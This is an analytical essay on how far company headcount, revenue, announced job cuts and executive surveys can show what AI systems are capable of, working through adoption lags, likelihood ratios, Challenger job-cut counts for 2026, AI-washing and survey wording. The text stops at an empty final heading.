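# What company headcount, output and research spending reveal about AI capability

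## How AI capability reaches company accounts

Forecasters often judge artificial intelligence (AI) capability by looking at how many people companies employ, what they sell and what they spend on research. AI capability means what tasks an AI system can do, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Company figures measure what happened at a business after managers bought the software, staff tried it and customers reacted. A forecaster who infers capability from those figures has to understand these intervening steps.

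AI test results and company accounts currently seem inconsistent. AI systems do so well on benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score them, that some tests become saturated, meaning that scores are too near the top to register further improvement. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which saturated all of the cybersecurity tests its maker, Anthropic, had for it. Yet *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries, conducted in the winter of 2025–26, in which about nine in ten reported no effect of AI on jobs or productivity at their own firm. The tests may overstate what AI can do at work, or the gains may be real but lost before they reach the accounts. There is some evidence for each explanation.

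### From a capable model to a reported figure

AI can change a company's reported figures only after several steps, any of which can fail. A model must be able to do a task, and the firm must adopt the model and reorganise work around it. Output, prices or staffing must then change, and the firm must report the change.

A high benchmark score shows that a model can do the tasks in the test, but jobs involve other work too. Chan and colleagues point out that benchmarks of AI research work leave out ambiguous objectives, coordination across projects and messy feedback. A model may fix a well-described software fault every time and still be little help when nobody knows which fault is affecting customers.

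Companies can fail to adopt AI even where the model is good enough. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) compared how much people used AI for various kinds of work with how often AI agents (systems that carry out a series of actions on their own) got realistic work scenarios right. Use was lower than the success rate. Part of that gap may be due to the usage data coming from older chats, but executives also say companies are deliberately cautious. Rob Hornby of the consulting firm AlixPartners told Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, that banks hold back because they could be liable when an agent buys something the customer never wanted.

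Adoption also varies in degree, which a yes-or-no survey question doesn't show. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025, but fewer than 10% used agents in nearly every business function. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked 734 finance chiefs and other senior executives what they expected to spend on AI in 2026. The median was $258 per employee at firms with 500 or more workers and $357 at smaller ones, mostly for subscriptions, services and training. Spending this small is unlikely to have transformed company accounts.

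Even if a firm adopts AI in earnest, the work around a task can limit the gain from speeding it up. Brian Elliott, who advises companies on the workplace, told Peck that AI has made writing code faster without speeding up the process of working out what to do with it. Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time between an idea and a finished feature, and AI makes that part three times as fast. Coding now takes 10% of the original total and everything else still takes 70%, so the feature is ready in 80% of the time. The team can therefore finish 25% more features per month, provided it has that many worth building. To gain more, the firm has to change the other 70%, which depends on people. *Position: Adopting AI in Practice Does Not Guarantee the Productivity Boost* (2026) lists the relevant factors as the mix of staff, their existing skill, the time they need to learn, their incentives, and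 how far the firm will adjust its targets.

Output can rise without increasing revenue, because competition can lower prices and so pass the gain to customers. If each worker produces 20% more and prices fall by a sixth, revenue per employee (a company's revenue over a period divided by its headcount) does not change. Improvements in quality may not show up in revenue either. Baslandze and colleagues found that executives' direct estimates of AI's effect on output per worker were higher than the effect implied by the same executives' answers about revenue and employment. They attribute the difference to these unmeasured quality improvements and to revenue that has yet to arrive. Executives may also overrate tools they have chosen and paid for, and a survey of this kind cannot rule this out.

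Finally, someone has to report the change, and the answer can depend more on the wording of the question than on what happened at the firm. The US Census Bureau used to ask businesses whether they had used AI to produce goods and services, and by late 2025 about 10% said yes. According to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), measured adoption jumped to about 18% when the Bureau broadened the question to AI use in any business function. What companies report also depends on the audience. Fortune reported that 374 companies in the S&P 500 had mentioned AI on calls with investors, most of them favourably. Executives have good reason to sound keen on such calls and much less reason to in a central bank's survey.

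Executives reporting AI's effect also have to work out how much of a change AI caused. In the four-country survey, they had to say how adopting AI had changed their firm's "volume of sales per employee" compared with three years earlier, according to slides by Bunn, one of the economists behind the survey. To answer well, an executive has to separate AI's effect from the effects of price changes, new products, a good or bad year for the industry and anything else that happened in that time. Few firms have records that would let them do this. The survey also leaves out firms that did not yet exist, as Yotzov and colleagues note, so it does not count any jobs at companies founded around AI.

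These losses multiply. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI could help with tasks that fill 40% of a firm's working hours, and staff use it for half of those hours. Suppose also that it saves 30% of the time when they use it, and half of the time saved goes into extra output. Then the same staff produce 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03, or about 3%, more output. Many firms' sales change by more than that from year to year, so an executive at one of them could sincerely answer "no effect".

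### Why real gains can go with hiring or with cuts

Headcount, the number of people a company employs at a given date, is the figure that gets into the news, and it has an awkward relation to productivity. By definition,

headcount = output ÷ output per worker.

Suppose AI raises a firm's labour productivity, measured as output per worker, by 20%. If the firm's output grows by 30% over the same period, headcount changes by a factor of 1.30 ÷ 1.20 = 1.083, so the firm ends up with about 8% more staff. If output stays flat, the factor is 1.00 ÷ 1.20 = 0.833, and the firm needs about 17% fewer people. The productivity gain is the same in both cases, and headcount differs because of how much more the firm could sell.

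Whether a firm adds or cuts staff when AI makes its workers more productive depends largely on how much more its customers buy. In the simplest case, labour is the only cost and the firm passes the whole saving on to customers, so a 20% rise in productivity cuts the price by a sixth. Headcount then stays the same if the number of units sold rises by 20%, grows if sales rise by more than that, and falls if they rise by less. A firm with a long queue of unmet orders may hire, while one that processes a fixed number of insurance claims probably won't.

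Baslandze and colleagues express the same identity in growth rates, so growth in revenue per employee equals revenue growth minus employment growth. This subtraction works only for small changes, and in the hiring example it would give 10% instead of 8%. The executives in their study expected AI to bring gains at firms of every size in 2026, with a median of 2.4% at large firms and 1.6% at small ones. But executives at large firms expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% on average, while those at smaller firms expected it to add a few jobs.

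The identity also doesn't let us infer productivity from headcount alone. A firm that loses 17% of its sales and dismisses 17% of its staff has had no productivity gain, yet its headcount falls by as much as that of a firm that uses much better software to produce the same output with 17% fewer staff. Anyone who wants to infer something about AI from headcount needs at least the output figure too, and even together the two figures show only whether productivity rose, not why.

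### How far a signal should move a forecast

A signal should change a forecast only as far as it is likelier in a world where AI capability is high than in one where it is low. Probability theory gives the exact rule. Write the forecast as odds, the probability of high capability divided by the probability of low capability. Then

new odds = old odds × (probability of the signal if capability is high ÷ probability of the signal if capability is low).

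In an invented example, a large company has a 0.6 probability of announcing job cuts if AI capability is high and 0.5 if it is low. The probabilities are close because companies cut jobs for many reasons. Their ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2, so an announcement should raise a forecaster's probability of high capability from 50% to about 55%, or from 20% to 23%. If the probability under low capability were 0.1, the ratio would be 6, and the forecaster who started at 50% should move to 86%. A dramatic announcement is therefore strong evidence of high capability only if similar announcements would be rare without it.

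Such signals are rarely independent, so they can't simply be added up. Ten cuts with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each would multiply the odds by about six if they were independent. But if a rise in interest rates caused all ten, the tenth adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

The same rule applies when most firms report no effect, but forecasters disagree about how much that should count against high capability. Someone who thinks firms are slow to adopt AI might put the probability of that result at 0.8 if capability were high and 0.95 if it were low. Starting from even odds, their probability of high capability would fall only to 46%. Someone who thinks firms would quickly adopt anything that worked might say 0.2 and 0.95, and would drop to 17%. (These numbers are invented too.) Both are using the same survey, and they reach different answers only because they disagree about how AI capability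 reaches company accounts.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to be close to the second position. In June 2025, on the website of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel wrote that large companies were holding back because the models lacked some fundamental abilities, which made it hard to get humanlike labour out of them, and not because managers were stodgy. In December, Patel (2025) put it more bluntly in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*: "Economic diffusion lag is cope for missing capabilities". Eleven months later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most. Patel's reasons were progress in fields where answers can be verified and evidence that AI was already speeding up work at the leading AI companies; they had little to do with ordinary firms' results.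 According to a revised text of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), the economist Daron Acemoglu, known for low estimates of AI's economic effect, conceded in an October 2026 interview that AI agents had arrived sooner than expected but maintained that adoption in production was still slow.

Timing also affects the ratio. A leading indicator changes before the thing being forecast, and a lagging indicator changes after it. Chan and colleagues treat tests of AI on research tasks as a leading indicator of whether AI could take over that research. Most company results lag capability because of the adoption lag, which is the time between AI becoming able to do a task and firms using it well enough to change their results. The executives surveyed in the winter of 2025–26 were looking back over three years, to a time when the models were far weaker. Productivity studies have a similar problem,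 since a disappointing result may accurately describe a model that is no longer in use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) observes that most of these studies have tested tools well behind the best available.

### Firms that use AI and firms that build it

The discussion so far covers firms that use AI. Forecasters can learn different things from the much smaller group that builds it. Headcount and revenue per employee at a bank or a retailer are evidence of how much the firm has benefited from the AI it could buy. At a company such as Anthropic, the same figures help forecasters estimate how fast better models are coming and how much of the development work AI already does.

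The same payment can look like success in an AI company's accounts and waste in its customer's. At a dinner for personnel executives that Peck attended, one guest described inheriting a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of the value it had created. The AI companies that sent the bill counted it as revenue. Fast-growing sales at an AI company show that customers are willing to pay, which is some evidence that the product works, but they don't show that customers have earned the money back. Customers' difficulties can also affect the AI company. Peck reports that Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, lists resistance to change inside organisations as an obstacle to its growth.

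Some figures are informative only for companies that build AI. One is spending on compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI models. Chan and colleagues propose tracking compute as a percentage of all spending on AI research and development, since a rising share could mean that machines are taking over work from researchers. The percentage would be meaningless for a retailer with a few hundred chatbot subscriptions. Chan and colleagues would also count an AI company's researchers separately from its sales, legal and product staff. They expect that researchers may become more valuable, and more numerous, until AI can do the whole job.

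Averages can mislead when they mix companies that sell AI with companies that have so far mostly paid for it. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, shared data in which revenue per worker had been flat at S&P 500 companies outside the "Magnificent Seven", a group of very large technology firms that includes Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet. Including those seven would add income from selling AI to the average for the index.

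## Announced job cuts and the reasons companies give

A company usually announces job cuts well before they show up in its accounts, and it usually gives a reason. Announcements therefore appeal to forecasters who want an early sign of what AI can do. Most of the US numbers they quote come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago outplacement firm, which employers pay to help dismissed staff find new work. Each month the firm adds up the job cuts that US-based employers have announced and sorts them by industry, place and reason.

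### How an announcement becomes a statistic

Challenger counts planned job cuts. CME Group (2026), which runs futures exchanges and explains economic releases to traders, warns that the count does not separate cuts due soon from those due much later. Some employers announce a range or spread the cuts over several years. In those cases, Challenger records the announced figure, according to a note in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026), so a plan that runs to 2030 can be counted entirely in a single month.

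One big employer can move the total. According to its *October Challenger Report* (2025), the firm tracked nearly 450 separate plans in October 2025, a busy month. An investor quoted by Quartz (2026) noted that UPS, the delivery company, was cutting 30,000 jobs because it was severing ties with Amazon. That equals 28% of all the cuts Challenger counted in January 2026.

Assigning a reason to job cuts takes judgement, as two cases in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026) show. The payments company Visa announced a 7% reduction as part of an efficiency push in which AI would reshape work, and Challenger filed those cuts under AI. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated 12 nursing positions after adopting new software. The nurses' union said that AI was replacing the nurses, which hospital leaders called misleading. Challenger filed the 12 cuts under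 "Technological Update (possibly AI)", so they are missing from its AI count. Montefiore's cuts are arguably better evidence of replacement than Visa's, because Montefiore already had its software and had removed specific jobs, while Visa was describing what AI would do.

In the firm's *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026), the job cuts listed under each reason add up exactly to that month's total, so each cut is counted under only one reason. Many employers give several reasons. If a company cites both AI and rising costs, the firm may attribute all of that company's cuts to AI, or none of them.

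Nobody verifies the reasons companies give for job cuts. The trade publication Human Resources Director (2026) makes this point in *AI job cuts near 21,000* and adds that announced cuts don't always turn into job losses. WARN notices, which federal and state laws require employers to file before large layoffs, offer a partial check on whether they do. The notices give sites and dates, and Blake (2026) used them in *List of companies laying off employees in December* to find more than 4,000 workers due to lose their jobs that month. A notice confirms that a company has scheduled a layoff, but not whether AI was a factor.

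### The count in 2026

US-based employers announced 692,510 job cuts from January to November 2026, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026). Much of the fall comes from the federal government, which had dismissed staff in early 2025 in a drive known as DOGE. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) attributes 293,753 cuts to that drive. Without the government sector, the decline is about 22%.

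But employers gave AI as a reason for 142,393 cuts in those 11 months, 160% more than a year earlier and 21% of the total. The monthly figures are much more erratic.

| Month of 2026 | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 108,435 | about 7,600 | 7% |
| February | 48,307 | about 4,800 | 10% |
| March | 60,620 | about 15,200 | 25% |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
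| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August | 52,881 | 3,462 | 7% |
| September | 43,281 | 3,961 | 9% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

(The AI figures for February and March are estimates from rounded percentages, and September's figures are what remains after subtracting the other months from the running totals.)

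October's figure for job cuts attributed to AI was about 3% of May's, and November's was more than 16 times October's. AI capability doesn't swing that much. Companies did not lose the use of their AI systems over the summer, and no system became 16 times more useful in November. A new model might do some task reliably enough to automate it for the first time, but firms would then need months to test it and plan layoffs, and they would not all finish in the same month.

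A single large plan would explain the jump much better. In November the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble (P&G) said it would cut 20% to 30% of its manufacturing and logistics jobs by 2030. *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026), in the Austrian magazine trend, says 52,000 people work in those areas, so the plan covers 10,400 to 15,600 jobs. Challenger's industry and state totals don't show how Challenger recorded the plan, but they include 15,790 cuts in Ohio, where P&G has its headquarters, against 1,380 a year earlier. If Challenger recorded all 15,600 cuts under AI, P&G accounts for 74% of November's AI figure, and all other employers for about 5,400 cuts. Many of the jobs would be outside the United States, since the 52,000 people work in 35 countries.

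So the 20,992 cuts may represent only a few management decisions, and a forecaster should weigh them as a few pieces of evidence.

The full-year increase is harder to dismiss because it averages over many plans, but part of it may reflect a change in labeling. Challenger listed 20,219 cuts as "possibly AI" in 2025 and 12 in the first eight months of 2026. If it had counted the 2025 cases as AI cuts, the 160% increase would shrink to about 90%, assuming few "possibly AI" cases came in after August. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, says companies' messaging has gone "from hedging to aggressively citing" AI.

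### Why a company might blame AI

AI-washing means attributing job cuts to AI when they were made for other reasons. The research firm Oxford Economics argued in a January 2026 briefing that some companies were doing this. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* that Oxford suspected them of trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story", because investors would rather hear about new technology than about weak demand or past over-hiring. Oxford also pointed out that employers had attributed only 4.5% of the cuts announced in the first 11 months of 2025 to AI, and that productivity growth should be accelerating if AI were replacing labour at scale, but generally was not.

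Oxford calls its claim about motives a suspicion, and its briefing came out before the spring surge in AI-attributed cuts, so the 4.5% figure is out of date. But its point about scale still holds. Between 1.5 and 1.8 million US workers lose their jobs each month, and the AI-attributed cuts announced in 2026 average about 13,000 a month, which is under 1% of that.

Carl-Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the Oxford Internet Institute, had also seen no "compelling evidence" that these firms were automating a lot of work, according to a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times (2026). He believed that many of the announcements were meant to impress investors. Such announcements do not reliably raise share prices. Shares in Block and Cisco rose significantly after theirs, but the Financial Times found that fewer than half of the past year's job-cut announcements were followed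 by a rise the next day. Companies that cited AI did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq index over the following 30 trading days, but many of them were software companies whose shares had already fallen hard, so their later returns are a poor guide to what investors thought of the layoffs.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said at a summit in India in February that some people were "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do" (Rogelberg 2026, *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*). He added that AI was also really displacing some jobs, but he did not know the proportions. His admission carries some weight because OpenAI gains when people believe AI can replace staff. But an AI company may also want to avoid the blame for other companies' layoffs.

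Over-hiring is the most plausible of the hidden reasons, especially in technology. Andy Challenger named both over-hiring and the industry's rapid turn to AI as causes of technology's job losses in 2025. A company that hired too many people during the pandemic boom can lay them off years later and attribute the cuts to AI, even if it has not adopted any AI tools.

Employers cited tariffs for 7,908 job cuts in 2025 but only 331 in the first eight months of 2026. Tariffs may have caused few cuts this year, or employers may prefer to give another reason. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, thinks companies use AI to explain away profit margins that shrank because they misjudged cautious consumers and geopolitical tensions.

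Other companies cut staff to pay for AI. The software company Atlassian said eliminating 1,600 roles would "self-fund further investment in AI". Autodesk, another software company, announced 1,000 job losses while redirecting money towards AI, and Oracle cut 21,000 roles this year as its AI investment grew. In CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs*, Andy Challenger likewise describes the money for those roles as going to AI. AI did cause these cuts, so they aren't quite AI-washing, but a company could make the same cuts even if AI could do none of the former employees' work. The cuts are evidence of how much the company wants to spend on AI, and perhaps of what it expects to get back.

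### Four companies over time

Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, cut about 4,000 workers in February 2026. Jack Dorsey, its co-founder, said that a much smaller team, "using the tools we're building, can do more and do it better". His claim is more informative than a promise for 2030 because it concerns AI that Block was already using or close to using. It can also be checked against Block's later results. If he is right, Block should be able to release products and answer customers at least as well as before, without rehiring for the same roles or sending the work to contractors. Block's share price rose after the announcement, but this shows only that investors liked the plan.

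Amazon's explanation for its job cuts changed during 2025. In June its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff in a memo that AI would reduce the company's corporate workforce over the next few years. In October, after Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts, he told investors that AI was not really the reason, at least not yet, and blamed the company's culture and layers of management. Scott Dylan, the investor whom Quartz interviewed, thinks Amazon backed away from the AI explanation and blamed over-hiring and too many managers instead. A more charitable reading is that Jassy was sincere both times, because the memo was a forecast and the October remark explained cuts already announced. On either reading, the memo does not justify counting the October cuts as evidence of AI capability.

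In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, which it called the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. Klarna kept the assistant, and its total headcount continued to fall, largely because it did not replace people who left, so the many commentators who took the new recruitment as proof that the AI had failed went too far. The AI could probably handle a great many routine chats, but managers overestimated how much more it could do. The two-thirds figure accurately measured how many chats the assistant handled, but not how well it handled them.

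P&G's plan is the vaguest about AI. Luc Reynaert, who runs product supply, told investors on 19 November that the cuts would include contractors and would contribute to $1.8 billion a year in productivity savings by the end of the decade. According to Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026), the cuts continue an effort of several years to lower supply-chain costs. TMTPost's *宝洁计划到2030年削减最多30%制造和物流员工*, a Chinese news report, links the plan to price pressure and notes that P&G expects commodity costs to add $1.4 billion to its spending this financial year. Sales rose 4% in the latest quarter, excluding acquisitions and currency effects, so weak demand isn't an obvious motive.

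P&G named AI among the reasons for its plan to cut jobs. But factory and warehouse automation can also mean robots and conveyor systems like those companies bought long before current AI models existed. To learn anything about AI from the plan, a forecaster would need to know how much of the savings depends on recent AI. Most of the cuts are also still to come.

### What the sceptics may be missing

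Some companies probably are replacing human work with AI. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, cut 4,000 customer support positions in September 2025. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, cites this as an example of AI already affecting customer service, and she sees boards increasingly ordering managers to automate these jobs. Customer support is a plausible place for replacement to start because support departments are large, boards regard them as a cost, and Klarna's experience suggests that AI can handle many routine enquiries.

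The Challenger count can also miss effects of AI because it covers only announced cuts, not vacancies that companies leave unfilled because they use AI. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, doubts that the big layoff announcements are credible, but thinks AI has enabled much of the decline in hiring because staff can do "a little bit more with less". Some employers may also avoid citing AI as a reason for cuts. Andy Challenger notes that citing it can drive away current and future employees, and he expects companies to become more careful as regulation takes shape. The number of jobs lost to AI could therefore be higher or lower than the number employers attribute to it.

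Many announced job cuts involve work that AI has not yet taken over. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, advises people to read past the headline, because companies often say they expect AI to cover the work: "Hadn't done it. They're just hoping." According to Dylan, Forrester similarly found in January that many companies announcing AI layoffs had no mature AI application ready to fill the roles.

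These cuts are still informative because they show what managers expect. Managers may have seen trials inside their own firm that outsiders haven't, and they stand to lose if they dismiss people whose work the AI then can't do. But their expectations are forecasts, so each deserves the weight of one more opinion about future capability, and less if the manager based it on benchmark results and sales presentations that the forecaster has already taken into account.

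Polls of managers are weaker evidence still. EconoTimes' *Survey* (2026) reports that 56% of US managers polled in November by ResumeTemplates.com expected their employer to cut staff in early 2027. ResumeTemplates.com serves people writing CVs, so it benefits from publicity about layoffs. The question also doesn't distinguish a company that will dismiss three people from one that will dismiss 3,000, and a manager can foresee a cut without knowing why it will happen. In the same article, Challenger's count for January to October was down 44% from the year before.

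### Telling replacement from relabelling

The facts that would show whether AI replaced the workers a company cut mostly emerge later, and some never become public. Suppose a support centre has 1,000 agents who handle 100,000 cases a month. The company dismisses 400 of them and credits AI. A year later, the remaining 600 agents still handle 100 cases each a month, or 60,000 in all. If AI is properly resolving the other 40,000, it has replaced the work of 400 people. But the agents' figures would be the same if customers now sent only 60,000 cases, if a contractor abroad had taken over 40,000, or if the AI closed 40,000 without solving the customers' problems.

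To tell these apart, a forecaster needs to know how many cases there were in total and who or what resolved them, including contractors. The number of customers who came back with the same problem would show whether quality held up. A system that was already resolving thousands of cases a month before the layoffs is much better evidence than one the company bought afterwards. If the company advertises the same jobs again within a year or so, while demand is steady, it probably cut more than the AI could cover.

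Companies could publish some of this now. Jason Schloetzer, who teaches at Georgetown University's business school, suggests that a chief executive who eliminates 500 positions might say that about 150 were cut because the company automated specific back-office functions, and the other 350 because of market conditions and a change of strategy. Under Challenger's single-reason method, all 500 could be attributed to AI. With the breakdown, a forecaster could set the 350 aside and ask which functions the company had automated, and with what.

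## What executives say AI has done at their firms

Surveys of executives reach the many firms that have not announced job cuts, as well as those that have. In both the four-country survey and the survey of finance chiefs, conducted around the end of 2025, executives reported small gains from AI so far and expected bigger ones soon.

### Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues asked executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia the same questions. They used existing survey panels, three run by central banks and the Australian one by Macquarie University. The US and UK panels recruit executives by telephone, verify their identities and don't pay them. This matters because paid online surveys of executives can attract impostors, who made up as much as 80% of respondents in one estimate Yotzov and colleagues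 cite. Sales and jobs figures from the US and UK panels have also tracked national output and employment for about ten years.

AI use was common but light. About 69% of firms used at least one of the AI technologies listed, which included text generation (41% of firms), robotics and autonomous vehicles. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% did not use it at all.

Each executive chose one of five answers to describe AI's effect: no impact, a small rise or fall (under 5%), or a large rise or fall (over 5%). They answered once for the past three years and once for the next three.

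| | Firms using AI | No effect on employment so far | No effect on productivity so far | Expected productivity gain over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78% | 89% | 91% | 2.3% |
| United Kingdom | 71% | 89% | 89% | 1.9% |
| Germany | 65% | 95% | 91% | 0.9% |
| Australia | 59% | 81% | 79% | 0.9% |
| All four | 69% | over 90% | 89% | 1.4% |

Australian firms were the least likely to use AI and the most likely to report that it had changed something. That is odd if the answers measure AI's effects well. The Australian sample was only 602 firms. Answers from the other three countries were weighted by employment, but Australia's were not, so some of the difference may come from larger firms counting for more in those three countries.

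The averages here count every small effect as 2.5% and every large one as 7.5%. On that basis, executives reported that AI had raised productivity by 0.29% over three years and left employment almost unchanged. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%. UK executives who expected cuts predicted that about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people.

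This coding hides very large effects, so the averages are least informative about the firms AI might change most, which are the ones of most interest to a forecaster. An executive who expects AI to raise productivity by 40% is counted as expecting 7.5%, the same as one who expects 6%. About 12% of executives expected a gain above 5%. If those executives expected 20% on average, the overall expected gain would be about 1.4 + 0.12 × 12.5 = 2.9%, double the published 1.4%.

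### What finance chiefs reported

The finance chiefs whom Baslandze and colleagues surveyed were more positive. When asked directly, they estimated that AI raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025 and expected a 3.0% gain in 2026, according to the study's *AI Survey Appendix*. Their answers about revenue and employment implied smaller gains of 0.6% in 2025 and 1.8% in 2026. The implied gains for 2026 were above 2% in finance and high-skill services, and lower in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services.

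These executives reported almost no effect on employment in 2025. Their expectations for 2026, scaled up to the whole US economy, imply about 502,000 fewer jobs (95% confidence interval 262,000 to 741,000), or less than 0.4% of the workforce. More than half of the losses would be in high-skill services. Half of the companies said AI would not replace any roles.

Firms that invested in AI to improve products or reach customers reported larger productivity gains, while those that wanted to cut labour costs did not report reliably larger gains. A forecaster who watches only headcount could therefore miss much of what executives think AI is doing for them. But the productivity measure is revenue per employee, which favours projects that bring in sales over those that save money on supplies or office space.

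Baslandze and colleagues attribute part of the gap between reported and implied gains to delayed revenue, since staff may do a task faster while still spending much of their time experimenting with AI and learning to use it. As evidence of a delay, they note that the gains executives reported for 2025 closely match the implied gains for 2026 in all four sectors.

This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same executives forecast the 2026 figures. An executive who overrates AI would probably also overrate the revenue it will bring next year. A controlled trial with software developers found that even people who use AI for their own work can misjudge how much time it saves. If actual results for 2026 imply a gain near 1.8%, they will support the delay explanation. If the implied gain stays near 0.6% while executives go on reporting 3%, the executives are probably overestimating.

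The two surveys also disagree. US executives in the four-country survey put AI's effect on productivity at under 0.3% over three years, while the finance chiefs reported 1.8% in one year. Differences in the questions may explain much of the gap. In the four-country survey, Yotzov and colleagues asked about the volume of sales per employee, so an executive whose staff wrote reports faster but sold nothing more should have answered "no impact". The finance chiefs could count the faster reports as output. In the survey of finance chiefs, Baslandze and colleagues also left out "not sure" answers, which raises the average if the unsure executives had noticed no effect. I think either number could be off by more than a factor of two.

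### Why ask executives, and where their answers mislead

Executives can sometimes tell how much AI contributed to their firm's results, because they know when the firm bought the software, which teams use it, and whether a big new contract explains a rise in sales. This works best when the effect is large and in one place, as when AI takes over most of a support centre's enquiries, and badly when AI saves a thousand people a few minutes each per day.

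Executives are likely to report small effects as zero. If each of the 89% of firms reporting no effect on productivity had in fact gained 0.5% over the three years, the average gain would be about 0.7% instead of 0.29%. Hardly any of those executives could have spotted a gain that small in their sales figures.

Managers also don't see everything their staff do with AI. In November 2025, about 41% of US workers said they used generative AI for work, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), while about 18% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. Firm size could explain most of that gap, since large firms use AI more and employ more people. Weighting firms by employment raises the 18% to 32%, according to the Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Some of the remaining gap may come from staff using chatbots without telling anyone.

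Yotzov and colleagues also put their questions to about 3,000 US employees. The employees were more positive than executives about what AI had done so far. They expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years, while US executives expected it to fall by 1.2%. Employees know their own tasks better than executives do, but few of them see sales figures or hiring plans.

Executives' expectations are also hard to interpret because news coverage can influence them. Between early 2025 and the following winter, UK executives raised their expected productivity gain from 1.5% to 1.9% and their expected job reduction from 0.8% to 1.4%. They may have been responding to better models or to a year of headlines about AI and jobs. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), Mark Ma reports no measurable link between management's optimism about AI and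 productivity.

Yotzov and colleagues defend the forecasts by showing that the executives in their panels predict their own firms' sales and employment well a year ahead. Those predictions are informative, but an extra percentage point of expected growth went with only about half a point of actual growth. They were also one-year forecasts of familiar quantities, and nobody has yet been able to check a three-year forecast of what AI will do.

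### Whether the answers changed in 2026

All these answers date from January 2026 or earlier, so they don't cover models released later that year. The UK panel offers the best later comparison. In November 2026 the Bank of England reported that firms on the panel put AI's effect on productivity over the past three years at around 0.5% (Heaton 2026, *Half a per cent in three years*). The UK figure the previous winter was under 0.3%.

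The two three-year periods mostly overlap, which makes the increase more striking. If AI added almost nothing in the months of 2023 that dropped out, it added about 0.2 percentage points in the months of 2026 that replaced them, nearly as much as in the whole previous three-year period. But these are small, rounded survey figures, and the Bank itself sees evidence of only a "modest" rise in productivity growth.

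The US Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 94.6% reported no change, and two years later 95.7% did, according to Tabarrok. In both winters, slightly more businesses reported an increase than a decrease. The answers barely changed, even though AI improved a great deal in between. But the second round ended in February 2026, so it too came before most of that year's models.

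The share of US businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026, according to Census data charted in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Firms had roughly predicted this rise. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20% and 23% of businesses surveyed from December to May expected to be using AI within six months. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that plans made at the start of 2025 also matched actual use by the end of June. Businesses seem to predict their own AI adoption well over six months, but predicting what AI will do for them is much harder.

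AI use grew fastest at large companies. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculated that AI use at firms with 250 or more employees rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. A year earlier, a widely shared chart from the investment firm Apollo had appeared to show AI use at large companies falling, but any decline was temporary.

Changes in the survey question's wording make comparisons over longer periods risky. The Bureau broadened the question in November 2025, then replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" on 19 October 2026, after an executive order. A business that reports using AI for its invoices may hesitate to report using super intelligence, even though the new question explains the term.

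Wording also helps explain why the Census figures are so far below the 78% of US firms in the four-country survey. The Census Bureau asks about the previous two weeks, while Yotzov and colleagues let executives pick from a list of technologies their firm currently used. Even among firms that count as users under the Census question, 57% used AI in three or fewer business functions, such as sales, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

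### What "no effect so far" can rule out

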